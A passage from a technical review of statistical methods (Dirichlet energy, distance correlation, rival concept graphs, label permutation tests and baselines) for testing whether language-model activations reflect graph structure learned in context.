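$R_{\text{pair}}$ depends on the distances between non-neighbours only through their total, so rearranging distant nodes doesn't change it as long as that total and the edge lengths stay the same. Comparing activation distances with hop counts also tests whether distant nodes are in the right places.

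### When the local and global scores disagree

The table gives the energy and the distance correlation for some idealised arrangements. The energy is expressed as a fraction of the way from chance to the best value, and the correlation is the Pearson correlation between straight-line distance and hop count.

| Arrangement | Energy, chance to best | Correlation with hops |
|---|---|---|
| 16-node ring: perfect circle | 1.00 | 0.975 |
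| 16-node ring: cut open and straightened | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 16-node ring: circle with 80% of variance as equal noise | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 4×4 grid: spectral layout | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4×4 grid: columns only, rows merged | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 16-word line: straight and evenly spaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16-word line: horseshoe | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The grid with merged rows has the same energy as the full grid, but its correlation with hop count is much lower, at 0.66. That would still look like a good score in a paper, which is a reason to compare scores with the roughly 0.95 that a good grid gets rather than with 0.

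The noisy circle shows the opposite disagreement, with a high correlation but an energy 80% of the way back to chance. Only 20% of the variance lies on the circle. The rest adds the same amount to the squared distance between every pair of words, roughly as independent noise in thousands of dimensions does when every word has the same number of occurrences. The added constant doesn't lower the correlation, which rises slightly, from 0.975 to 0.99, because the constant makes the relationship between distance and hops straighter. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the graph accounts for much of the variation among the node vectors.

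Both scores can fail to detect the graph when another structure has more variance. In the scrambled weekdays example, suppose again that the prompt's ring links each day to the day two later. If 70% of the variance lies on the calendar circle and 30% on a perfect copy of the prompt's ring, the correlation with hops on the prompt's ring is −0.17. Measuring distances only within components three and four, where Park and colleagues found the prompt's ring, would recover that ring.

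Similarity scores often disagree like this. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt observe that widely used measures often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in random initialisation learn similar representations.

### The replication in Gemma and OLMo

Lepori and colleagues ran the broadest test of both scores on graph tracing, using four graphs and four instruction-tuned models (Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion). They correlated the Euclidean distance between each pair of node vectors with the Manhattan distance between the words' positions (the number of rows plus the number of columns separating them). On a line or a grid, this equals the hop count. They write the correlation as "Corr", which normally means Pearson's.

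Their results show that the effect Park and colleagues reported also appears in models other than Llama and Gemma 2, and with more than one score. Both scores were about equally good whether the walk was in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, although the models predicted the next word much less reliably when the walk was in the user's message.

Lepori and colleagues' appendix results are less tidy for OLMo 2 on the 16-word line. When the walk was in the model's reply, the structure appeared quickly and collapsed much later in the context. The correlation was highest at a context length of 150 in that format, but at 1,400 when the walk was in the user's message. The second format evidently had no similar early peak and collapse, so the collapse is not a fixed property of this model and graph. Lepori and colleagues don't explain it. A study that measured only one long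 context would have missed the early structure.

The other case is Gemma 3 4B on the 5×5 grid, where the correlation rose although the curves were less orderly overall. Noise that grows along with the structure could produce this combination, because it raises the energy and barely changes the correlation, as in the noisy circle. The rise is hard to interpret. With the walk in the model's reply, the correlation averaged over the last and third-to-last layers peaked at only 100 tokens, so either most of the rise was over by then or it happened in a different layer. A 50-token window also contains each corner word of the grid only 1.25 times on average, so some node vectors at that length come from a single occurrence, and unequal visits alone create a positive correlation on a grid.

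### Two statistics called distance correlation

Lepori and colleagues call their score "distance correlation", but it differs from the established statistic of that name. Their score is an ordinary correlation between raw distances, which can be negative. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) designed the established statistic, in *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances*, to detect any kind of dependence between two sets of measurements. It subtracts the row and column means from each distance table, adds back the overall mean, averages the products of matching entries, normalises the result and takes a square root. It lies between 0 and 1, and its population value is 0 only if the two variables are independent.

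On small graphs, the ordinary correlation between two lists of distances can differ greatly from the 2007 distance correlation of Székely and colleagues. When one table holds hop counts, a perfect circle of 16 nodes scores 0.99 on the 2007 statistic and 0.975 on the ordinary correlation. Sixteen vectors that are all equally far apart score 0.66 on the 2007 statistic, but their ordinary correlation is undefined because the distances don't vary. Software functions called "distance correlation" usually compute the 2007 statistic, so anyone reproducing the results of Lepori and colleagues should correlate the two lists of distances directly.

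## Choosing the graph and testing it against rivals

All three scores require the researcher to supply a concept graph. The same 16 vectors can fit several graphs, so a good score for one graph doesn't rule out a better score for another. Researchers take concept graphs from the process that generated the data, from an ontology, from word counts, from the model's attention, or from distances among the activations themselves. These sources differ mainly in how independent the graph is of the activations under test.

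### The process that generated the data

In graph tracing, the researcher draws the graph and randomly assigns words to it before running the model. The activations therefore can't have influenced the choice of graph, which makes this the safest source. The main remaining risk is that the prompt reveals a different graph from the one the researcher drew. After 50 tokens, a walk on the 4×4 grid has crossed each of the 24 edges about twice on average, but it has usually missed some. At short context lengths, the graph of edges crossed so far is a fair rival to the full grid.

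The graph's nodes also have to correspond to the items that have vectors. *Spectral Journey* (2025) examines transformers that predict shortest paths and whose tokens stand for edges, not nodes. The appropriate graph there is the line graph, which has one node for each original edge and links two nodes if their original edges share an endpoint. Edge tokens with similar embeddings tended to be close in the line graph's spectral layout. The 16-node ring's line graph is another 16-node ring, but the 4×4 grid's has 24 nodes and 52 links, so comparing edge vectors with the original grid would test the wrong shape.

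Positions in space don't come with edges, so building a graph from a physical layout requires a choice of scale. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) compares a vision-language model's activations with 3D coordinates by rank-correlating their similarity matrices. For each scene, it sets a scale parameter to half the median distance between pairs. If similarity always decreases with distance, changing the scale doesn't affect the rank correlation, because the order of the pairs stays the same. Changing the scale would affect a Dirichlet energy that used the similarities as edge weights.

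### Ontologies

WordNet is a hand-built database that links nouns by "is-a" relations, such as bird to animal. Turning it into a graph requires several choices. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, needed a tree, but a WordNet noun can have several parents, so they chose the parents that put each word deepest. They kept only words that are single tokens in Google's Gemma and unambiguous among the candidates. When an excluded word lay between two others, they joined those two directly, which shortens the distance between them.

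To check one consequence of these decisions, they measured how often two words appear near each other in text. This frequency falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in both the original WordNet and the simplified tree. In their taxonomy of organisms, the fitted curve drops to 29% of its previous value with each extra step.

That taxonomy has seven nodes, with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. The slowest non-constant pattern of its Laplacian has eigenvalue 0.268 and separates plants from animals. The next two patterns, both with eigenvalue 1, separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Nava and Wyart derive the same coarse-to-fine order from word co-occurrence, without using the Laplacian. They then find that order in word2vec, a simple word-embedding method, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score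 possible next words.

WordNet distance predicts co-occurrence, so a good score on a WordNet tree can't show whether the model represents the hierarchy itself or only reflects which words appear together.

### Word co-occurrence

Several papers from 2026 start from the word counts instead. They use a normalised co-occurrence matrix,

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

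where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same window of text, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the result that the principal components of simple word embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. They observe that the co-occurrence of two months approximately depends only on the interval between them. A matrix with that property has waves as its eigenvectors, so the months form a circle. Karkada and colleagues find a matching circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

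These waves are eigenvectors of the ring's Laplacian and of the Laplacian of any other graph whose edges depend only on the interval between months, such as one that joins each month to the next two. Matching the waves therefore supports a whole family of graphs. Only the order of the waves, from most to least variance, can favour one graph over another.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) gives scores for the months, using a 17-million-word Wikipedia corpus. The first two principal components trace a circle once over the year, with variances of 2.17 and 1.59. The next two trace it twice, with variances of 0.88 and 0.76. If these are pure waves, the four components together have a normalised energy of 0.49 on the ring of months, where the lowest possible value is 0.27 and chance is 2.18. Including the remaining components would raise the energy.

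The paper also shows that the fit depends on what counts as a node. The word "may" occurs 19,115 times in the corpus, about six times as often as the other months, because it is usually a verb. Keeping only occurrences right after a digit, right before two digits or next to another month left 3,129. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors then rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

The verb distorts the entries for May so much because of the formula for $M^*$. If May the month appears near June twice as often as chance, the entry is 0.67. If the verb then multiplies the count of "may" by six and never appears near June, the ratio falls from 2 to 1/3 and the entry becomes −1. Negative entries are also a problem when $M^*$ is used as edge weights, because the Dirichlet energy can then be negative and its minimum no longer means that neighbours are close.

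A graph based on direct co-occurrence can also miss the relevant structure. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appear together and retrained the embeddings, and the months still formed a circle at moderate embedding dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. A graph built by counting how often months appear together would have no edges in this corpus, so comparing how each month co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary would be a better basis for the edges.

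### Graphs built from the model itself

An attention matrix holds a weight for how much each token draws on each earlier one, so it is already a weighted graph over tokens. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) makes these matrices symmetric and pools the attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights) into one graph per layer. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) treats the hidden states as signals on such a graph. It reports that the graph was better connected and the signals were smoother for simpler number sequences.

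That result shows why it is hard to use attention to test a concept graph. If the graph changes with the input, a fall in energy may come from changes in the edges rather than in the vectors. A researcher can separate the two by holding the attention graph from one input fixed and using it to score the vectors from another.

The comparison is also partly circular. Attention adds to each token a weighted mix of information from the tokens it attends to. This can make linked tokens more alike, which lowers the energy on the attention graph.

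Testing activations against a graph of their own nearest neighbours is circular reasoning. Suppose a network puts 16 words at equal intervals around a circle in an arbitrary order. Joining each word to its two nearest neighbours gives a 16-node ring, and the activations' normalised energy on that ring is 0.152, the best possible value. Any other order would give the same score.

Nearest-neighbour graphs are still useful for comparing two sets of vectors, as Sarkar does with an image model and a text model. A researcher could also build the graph from half the prompts and score node vectors from the other half. That would test whether the neighbours are stable, but not whether they match a hypothesis. Settings for large graphs don't carry over to small ones. Sarkar joins each of 1,000 points to its 15 nearest neighbours, but with 16 words the same rule would join every pair.

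### Density, edge weights and the Laplacian

On a complete graph, where every pair of nodes is joined, the normalised energy is the same for every embedding. The Laplacian is $L = nI - J$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones. Multiplying centred node vectors by $J$ gives zero, so the energy is $n$ times the total variance, and the normalised energy is $n$.

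Dense graphs come close to this limit. The graphs in the table are built from the 16-node ring by joining each word to every other word within a given number of hops. A perfect circle gets the best score in every row.

| Words joined up to | Edges | Best score | Chance | Best as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 16 | 0.152 | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 2 hops | 32 | 0.738 | 4.27 | 0.17 |
| 4 hops | 64 | 3.97 | 8.53 | 0.47 |
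| 7 hops | 112 | 14 | 14.9 | 0.94 |
| 8 hops (all pairs) | 120 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

At seven hops, a perfect circle scores only 6% below a random arrangement, so a small amount of noise could hide the difference. Changing the scale of Gaussian edge weights produces the same range of outcomes. Only the closest pairs count when the scale is small, but as it grows very large, all the weights become nearly equal and the graph is effectively complete.

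If we convert each score to the fraction of the distance from chance to the best value, multiplying all the graph's weights by the same number leaves this fraction unchanged. So does adding the same weight to every pair of nodes, because that adds the same constant to the score, to chance and to the best value. The simpler ratio of score to chance does change when every pair gains weight.

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, 1% of the steps in a walk jumped to a random word. They treat the jumps as a complete graph, which penalises every non-constant pattern equally, whether it varies slowly or quickly, though they describe it as adding purely high-frequency components. Because the penalty is equal, adding a little of the complete graph to the ordinary Laplacian leaves the eigenvectors and their order unchanged. The 4×4 grid is therefore still the right graph for testing the activations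 from these walks.

Whether to normalise the Laplacian by degree matters whenever nodes have different degrees. *Geometry of Reason* examines both versions, which is a sensible check. The entries of the normalised Laplacian's first eigenvector are proportional to the square roots of the node degrees. Sarkar describes this eigenvector as constant, but on a nearest-neighbour graph with unequal degrees it isn't, so discarding it doesn't remove the constant pattern exactly.

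### The grid reweighted by visits

Edge weights can also represent a hypothesis about what the model does, as in the reweighted grid of Yang and colleagues. In their theory, each word directs some of its attention to earlier occurrences of its neighbours, in proportion to how often each neighbour has occurred. A word on the side of the grid, next to a corner, has neighbours with degrees 2, 3 and 4. It gives 2/9 of this attention to the corner, 3/9 to the other side word and 4/9 to the inner word, instead of a third to each. This pulls the words on the border of the grid inwards.

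Weighting each edge by the product of its two words' visit rates gives exactly these proportions. If the rates are proportional to degree, edges at a corner have weight 6 and edges between inner words have weight 16.

Yang and colleagues conclude that this reweighting compresses the edges of the model's grid, and that Park and colleagues' explanation, unequal visits, is not the most fundamental one.

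The evidence for the better fit is visual. Yang and colleagues plot the plain layout, the reweighted layout and the model's principal components side by side. They rotate the two layouts to match the principal components, which is legitimate because the eigenvalues coincide, but they give no score. The theory also contains a slip. They define the visit rates as the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, which would make inner words 2.6 times as frequent as corners, but a random walk visits them only twice as often. Under their definition, a node's weighted degree is proportional to the square of its visit rate, so normalising by degree cancels the weights and returns the plain adjacency matrix. The captions attribute the two layouts to the plain matrix and the normalised reweighted matrix, so the plots would be identical. The reweighted plot presumably uses the true visit rates.

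With the true rates, the reweighted grid is a real rival to the plain one, but Dirichlet energy barely differs between them. The plain grid's spectral layout has an energy of 18% of chance on the plain grid and 19% on the reweighted one. The compression at the edges is a better test if the researcher measures it on node vectors with equal numbers of occurrences.

### A week with three possible rings

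The days of the week allow an exact comparison of rival graphs. Joining each day to the next gives the calendar ring. Joining every second day also gives a single ring (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday), and so does joining every third day. All three rings have seven nodes and seven edges, so they share a chance level of 2.33. The table gives the normalised energy of two representations. The first is a perfect calendar circle. The second is a mixture with 70% of its variance on that circle and 30% on a perfect circle for the every-second-day ring.

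| Graph | Calendar circle | 70/30 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Each day joined to the next | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Every second day joined | 2.45 | 1.94 |
| Every third day joined | 3.80 | 3.39 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 |

The three rings' scores always sum to 7, for any embedding, because each pair of days is joined in exactly one ring and the rings together form the complete graph, which always scores 7. If one ring scores below chance, the other two must average above chance, so their poor scores are not additional evidence for the calendar.

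The mixture scores better than chance on two graphs, so choosing only the best one would miss the second circle. The scores for the every-second-day ring also conflict, because its energy is better than chance but its distance correlation for the same mixture, calculated earlier, is −0.17.

Park and colleagues created a conflict of this kind by scrambling the order of the weekdays. The calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The new ring's Dirichlet energy fell as the context grew longer, but only in those latter two components.

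The model's predictions also shifted from following the calendar to following the new ring. The tendency to follow the calendar dropped quickly, then faded slowly. The model could therefore use the new ring for prediction while the calendar still accounted for more of the variance.

A ring in components three and four has a rival explanation. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts that a cyclic concept produces a second circle that goes round twice per cycle, and the months showed one in those components. For the days of the week, this second circle puts each day next to the days three away from it, so it produces the every-third-day ring even without the prompt's influence. A randomly shuffled ring is unlikely to match this circle exactly but could match it in part.

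Park and colleagues' energy curves are evidence against this explanation, because a circle left over from training wouldn't move closer to the prompt's ring as the context grew. The paper plots the curves without reporting their values, and shrinking vectors could explain some of the fall in energy. The change in predictions still makes it likely that most of the new ring comes from the prompt.

A more direct test is to remove the calendar's two low eigenvectors from the node vectors and score the new ring on what remains. In the 70/30 mixture, this would lower the energy on the every-second-day ring from 1.94 to 0.75, the lowest possible value. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over the four other patterns, the energy would be 2.28. Unlike choosing components three and four, this test doesn't depend on how much variance each circle has.

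### A ring and a grid in the same prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested two graphs against each other, a 16-node ring and a 4×4 grid. They built prompts from 100-token segments, each taken from a walk on one of the graphs, and varied the probability of choosing the ring from 0 to 1. They claim that the model encodes both graphs in orthogonal subspaces, based on 1,400-token prompts that mixed the graphs in equal proportions and used the same 16 words for both. They argue that a model that only copied local transitions would instead produce one blended arrangement.

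The evidence for separate subspaces consists of PCA plots with edges drawn in. According to the caption, the upper row has the grid's edges and the lower row shows the "same plots" with the ring's edges. If the points have the same positions in both rows, the plots can't show that the graphs occupy different components. They could only show that each set of edges looks plausible over the same points, and drawing the edges makes it easier for either set to look plausible. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report no energy or overlap for either graph in these mixed prompts. Their interventions on the activations are separate evidence that the model carries information about which graph is in use.

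Averaging could also make both graphs appear in the node vectors when the model never represents both at the same time. If the model arranges the words as a ring during ring segments and as a grid during grid segments, a mean over the whole prompt adds the two arrangements together. A short window at the end could instead miss one graph, because the last 50 tokens could all come from the other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues mention both averaging over all positions and using a trailing window. Computing separate node vectors for ring segments and grid segments would show whether each set contains both graphs.

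Even a perfect encoding of two graphs would get mediocre scores on both. Suppose half the variance lies on a perfect ring and half on a perfect grid, with the words placed independently on the two graphs. The normalised energy would average about 1.14 on the ring and 1.89 on the grid, each halfway between chance and the best possible value. An arrangement that blends the ring and the grid could give similar totals, so distinguishing it from a double encoding would require scoring different sets of components separately.

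### Ranking rival graphs

Raw scores on different graphs are not comparable. Suppose the same 16 vectors have a normalised energy of 1.5 on the ring, where chance is 2.13, and 1.9 on the grid, where chance is 3.20. The vectors are 32% of the way from chance to the best possible score on the ring and 50% of the way on the grid, so the grid fits better despite its higher energy. Each graph's score should therefore be compared with its own chance level before it is compared with other graphs' scores. For distance correlation, chance is 0 on every graph, but the highest score a layout can reach still differs between graphs.

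Every rival graph should use the same node vectors, because omitting some words from one graph changes both its chance level and the noise in its score.

The rule can still separate two graphs only narrowly when one contains the other. A 4×4 grid contains a 16-node ring, for example, because a closed path can pass through all 16 cells using 16 of the grid's 24 edges. An evenly spaced grid arrangement has an energy of 0.6 on the grid and 0.4 on the ring, which is 19% of chance in both cases. As a fraction of the distance from chance to best, it scores 0.99 on the grid and 0.87 on the ring, so the ring looks like a strong candidate even though the arrangement is exactly a grid.

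The ring leaves out eight of the grid's edges. The pairs joined by these edges should be as close as other neighbours if the activations are shaped like a grid, and farther apart if they are shaped like a ring. Comparing these pairs directly is more informative than comparing totals over each graph's edges, because the two graphs share most of their edges.

A preferred graph can also look better than it should if it is compared with only a few rivals. Seven days can form 360 rings, few enough to score them all. On a perfect calendar circle, the calendar ring scores 0.75 (lower is better), and the closest rivals, the seven rings that swap two adjacent days, score 1.24. If a swapped ring scores better than the calendar ring on real activations, the vectors form at best a distorted version of the calendar. Sixteen words can form more than 600 billion rings, so a researcher has to sample them,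 as a label permutation test does.

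## Baselines and significance

The label permutation test is one of several baselines, and each removes a different possible cause of a good score.

| Baseline | Question it answers | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Does the calculation return chance when there is no structure? | Replace the activations with Gaussian noise |
| Label permutation | Do the vectors fit the graph better in their true places than in random ones? | Reassign the node vectors to nodes at random |
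| Rewired graph | Do these particular edges matter, or would any edges with the same degrees do? | Swap the ends of pairs of edges, then rescore the same vectors |
| Words without context | Was the geometry there before the prompt? | Collect each word's vector with no walk before it |
| Untrained network | Does the geometry depend on training? | Run the same prompts through the same architecture with random weights |
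| Early layer | Does the geometry develop with depth? | Score one of the first layers |
| Shuffled walk | Does word order matter, or only word frequency? | Shuffle the walk's words and rerun the model |

### The label permutation test

The test has three steps:

1. Compute the score with every node vector at its true node.
2. Reassign the 16 vectors to the nodes at random and recompute the score. Repeat this $K$ times, for example 9,999.
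3. Count the $r$ random assignments that score at least as well as the true one, and compute $p = (1 + r)/(K + 1)$.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses this formula to compare pairs of networks. Adding 1 counts the true assignment as one of the possible ones, so $p$ can never be zero. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a comparison of word meanings across 81 languages, reports $p = 0.0005$ for all 16 combinations of settings, the smallest value 2,000 permutations can give.

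Step 2 differs slightly between the three scores:

- **Normalised energy:** Reorder the rows of the node-vector matrix and recompute the sum over edges. The total variance stays the same. Lower scores are better.
- **Subspace overlap:** Compute the principal components once, reorder the nodes' scores on them, and recompute the cosines with the low eigenvectors. Higher scores are better.
- **Distance-matrix correlation:** Reorder the rows and columns of the activation distances together, then recompute the correlation. Higher scores are better.

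The permutation test for distances is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of disease. Shuffling the 120 distances individually would be wrong, because most of the resulting tables could not come from any arrangement of 16 points.

Random vectors are a poor substitute for shuffling labels because they understate how much the energy varies by chance. Sixteen Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean normalised energy of 2.13 on the ring, with a standard deviation of only 0.008. Shuffling the labels of a perfect circle gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.34. A score of 2.0 is therefore about 17 standard deviations below the mean for random vectors, but less than half a standard deviation below it for shuffled labels. For real activations, the standard deviation falls between these two, since their variance is usually concentrated in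 far fewer than 4,096 directions.

Random vectors are more useful for checking a method that involves fitting. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map from activations to two or four dimensions, in which short distances should predict edges. Such a map could produce apparent structure from noise, but when they replaced the activations with Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to about 0.5, which is chance level (1 is perfect).

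### Relabellings that leave the graph unchanged

Rotating the labels of a ring by one place, or reversing their order, gives the same ring and so the same score. A 7-node ring has 14 such symmetries (seven rotations, each with or without a reversal), so the 5,040 ways of assigning seven days to the nodes produce only 360 distinct rings. No $p$-value from permuting the labels can be lower than 1/360, or about 0.0028.

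Software can easily report a smaller p-value by mistake. Among 9,999 random assignments, about 28 will reproduce the true ring exactly. If the code counts only scores strictly better than the true one, or if rounding makes the tied scores differ in the last digit, those 28 are not counted and the result is $p = 0.0001$. Scoring all 360 rings instead of sampling them avoids the problem.

Larger graphs have plenty of distinct labellings for a permutation test. The 16-node ring has 32 symmetries, which leaves 654 billion distinct labellings, and the 4×4 grid has 8, which leaves 2.6 trillion. The 10-node ring that Park and colleagues used has 181,440.

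More prompts don't lower the limit for the calendar ring, because the days have only one true order. Drawing several new orders at random does lower it in the scrambled-weekday experiment. Two independent orders give $360^2$, or 129,600, combinations.

### Why 120 pairs are not 120 samples

Standard software also reports a $p$-value for a correlation, but the calculation assumes that the data points are independent. The 120 distances among 16 words are not independent, because each word contributes to 15 of them.

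Suppose we test for a 16-word line in activations that contain no line. Fifteen words are equally far apart, and the remaining word, which happens to be at one end of the hypothesized line, is farther from all of them. The correlation between distance and hop count is 0.24. If the 120 word pairs were independent, the one-sided $p$ would be about 0.004. But the correlation depends only on the position of the one distant word, which had a 2 in 16 chance of being at an end, so the Mantel test gives $p = 0.125$.

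*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) deals with the same problem when comparing Wikipedia's language editions. Each concept affects the distances between all 190 pairs of languages, so the study permutes the concepts' labels instead of treating the pairs as independent samples. A permutation test gives a valid $p$-value despite the dependence between pairs but doesn't remove that dependence, so an ordinary standard error computed over the 120 pairs would still be wrong.

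### When shuffled labels are the wrong comparison

The label permutation test can also give a tiny $p$-value when there is no geometry. On the 4×4 grid, the noise from unequal visits alone gives expected squared distances that correlate with hop count at 0.43. If the measured distances matched these expected values, only one in 900,900 random assignments would give as high a correlation. The labels would matter, but only because they determine how often each word occurs.

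The same noise would give a normalised energy of 3.01 on the grid, slightly better than the chance value of 3.20. There are several ways to allow for this effect.

Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, averages over the last four occurrences of each word instead of using a fixed window. Once every word has appeared four times, each average uses the same number of occurrences and so has about the same amount of noise.

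**Restricted shuffling.** *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles words only among words of the same length, so that length can't explain a good score. The equivalent for a grid is to shuffle corner words, other side words and inner words only within their own groups. This leaves 2.9 million distinct labellings, which is enough for a permutation test. The test is stricter than unrestricted shuffling because words keep their approximate distance from the centre. For an evenly spaced grid, the average shuffled energy falls from 3.20 to 2.70, which is still far above the unshuffled grid's 0.6.

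Rewiring a graph means replacing two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b, unless one of the new edges already exists. Repeating this many times, and discarding any graph that falls into separate pieces, gives a random graph in which every word has as many neighbours as before. The energy due to noise is the sum over words of degree times noise, so it is 3.01 on the true grid and on every rewired graph, and any advantage for the true grid must come from something else. Rewiring adds nothing for a ring, since a connected graph in which every node has two neighbours is always a ring.

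**Shuffled walks.** Shuffling the words of the prompt keeps their frequencies, but consecutive words are no longer always neighbours on the graph. On the grid, about 21% of consecutive pairs will still be neighbours by chance, compared with 100% in the walk. This is the only one of the four methods that requires running the model again, but it also captures any effect that frequency has inside the model. Shuffling the whole prompt destroys the walk's tendency to stay in one region, while shuffling within blocks of about 50 words preserves it. Comparing the two versions therefore shows whether the geometry depends on immediate neighbours or just on words appearing in the same stretch of text.

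A good score may also come from the lengths of the vectors. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses label shuffling for a decoding score, but for two of its geometric scores it randomly reorders the activation dimensions, separately for each condition. Doing this to node vectors would keep each vector's length but destroy nearly all of its relationship to the other vectors, so any remaining fit to the graph would come mostly from the lengths.

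### Words without context, untrained networks and early layers

Lepori and colleagues ran the only out-of-context comparison among the graph-tracing studies discussed here. They took each word's vector from prompts where it was the first word of the walk, computed the normalised energy of these vectors, and divided it by the energy of the same words' vectors in the walk's last window. They plotted this ratio next to the one for the worked examples that followed the walk.

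Because the words are unrelated and their places on the graph are random, vectors without context should score about chance on average. The comparison is still useful because it shows how large the ratio would be if the worked examples had lost all of the walk's geometry. It doesn't correct for noise, though, because a word's first-position vector is the same in every prompt with the same text before the walk, while vectors from the walk and the examples vary with what came before.

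This baseline matters much more for concepts with an existing structure, such as weekdays. A calendar circle that is present without any walk can score well or badly on the prompt's ring depending on how the researcher scrambled the days, so the relevant measure is the change in score from the words without context to the words in the walk.

An untrained network can pass a label permutation test. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compares how different image and text encoders arrange the same words. Every comparison, including those with a randomly weighted network, scored better than all 1,000 of its permutations. A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, so a small $p$-value doesn't show that a network learned the structure. The size of the gap between the trained and untrained networks is better evidence.

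Using an early layer as the baseline takes less compute because its activations come from the same run of the model. At the input to the first layer, each word has the same vector in every walk. Comparing later layers with this baseline can show where the graph's structure appears, but the comparison needs a normalised score.

### Repeating the experiment with new word assignments

Running more walks over one layout of words doesn't show whether the result holds for other layouts. Ransome repeated the 4×4 grid experiment 10 times in Llama-3.1-8B and compared the planes spanned by the top two principal components in the model's 4,096-dimensional space. When the words and their positions stayed the same, the planes were very similar. When the same words moved to new positions, the planes were barely aligned, and when the words were also new, they were almost unrelated.

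Ten walks over one layout are close to ten copies of one result. The reproduction in ICLR Blogposts uses a single layout, and its shaded band shows how much accuracy varies over 16 walks with the words in those positions.

The better unit of replication is a new random assignment of words to nodes. Lepori and colleagues averaged their energy and distance-correlation curves over 50 assignments. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* first averages its accuracy scores over starting nodes within each of its 200 assignments, then takes the standard error over assignments. The same procedure works for geometry scores.

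In each round, a joint permutation test shuffles the labels separately within every assignment and averages the scores. With 50 assignments, the standard deviation of the shuffled average is about a seventh of that for one assignment, so on the ring it falls from 0.34 to 0.05. An average energy of 1.95 would then be clearly significant, although it is only 9% of the way from chance (2.13) to the best value (0.152). With enough assignments, almost any small effect is significant, so the $p$-value should be reported with the effect size.

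### Searching over layers, lengths and components

A researcher who reports the best of many scores needs to compare it with the best of many chance scores. Shuffled labels on a 16-node ring give a distance correlation that averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real average is lower, but Gröger and colleagues note that the best chance score still rises with the number of comparisons. Searching context lengths from 100 to 1,600 tokens in steps of 50 multiplies the number of scores by 31. Choosing the best of the 105 pairs of principal components raises the chance overlap from 0.13 to about 0.35.

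The correction is to repeat the search inside the permutation test:

1. Compute the score for every layer, context length and pair of components that was open to choice, and keep the best.
2. Shuffle the labels once and apply the same shuffle everywhere.
3. Recompute all the scores and keep the best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the true best score with the shuffled best scores.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this when it compares networks. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the $p$-value by the number of comparisons, doesn't account for this similarity and can make a test impossible to pass. For seven weekdays and 32 layers, the smallest possible corrected $p$-value is 32/360, or 0.089. Repeating the search over layers for each shuffle keeps the smallest possible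 $p$-value at 1/360, or 0.0028.

These corrections can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow. After they corrected for chance similarity and for searching over layers, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, though neighbouring items still tended to match. A later paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), disputes part of this. It shows that when layers have different chance levels, the correction can reverse the ranking of two pairs of models, so the correction itself could have removed the trend.

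In graph tests, the chance value of normalised energy is the same at every layer, but the spread around it varies. Suppose shuffled scores on the ring have a standard deviation of 0.34 at one layer and 0.05 at another. A true score of 1.8 at the second layer is more than six standard deviations below chance. But shuffled labels at the first layer score 1.8 or lower about one time in six, so the $p$-value corrected for choosing the best layer would be at least 0.16. Converting each score to standard deviations from its own layer's chance value before choosing the best avoids this problem.

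### Controls in published studies

| Study | Baselines for the geometry | Controls for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Standardised energy, to rule out merged vectors | No change, and a random vector |
| Lepori and colleagues | Words without context | No interventions on activations |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues | None | Random vectors of equal length, and shuffled graph labels |
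| ICLR Blogposts | Random vectors, before and after mixing in neighbours | Random attention heads |
| Ransome | Expected distance between random planes | A random subspace |
| Matsutani and colleagues | Random vectors | Random subspaces of equal dimension |

Researchers have mostly been more careful with their interventions, in which they change the activations and measure the effect on predictions, than with their geometry scores. For example, Kowalyshyn et al. shuffled graph labels to test a vector they added to the activations, but gave no chance level for their Dirichlet energy. Park et al., Lepori et al., Kowalyshyn et al., Ransome and ICLR Blogposts all report geometry without a label permutation test or a shuffled walk.

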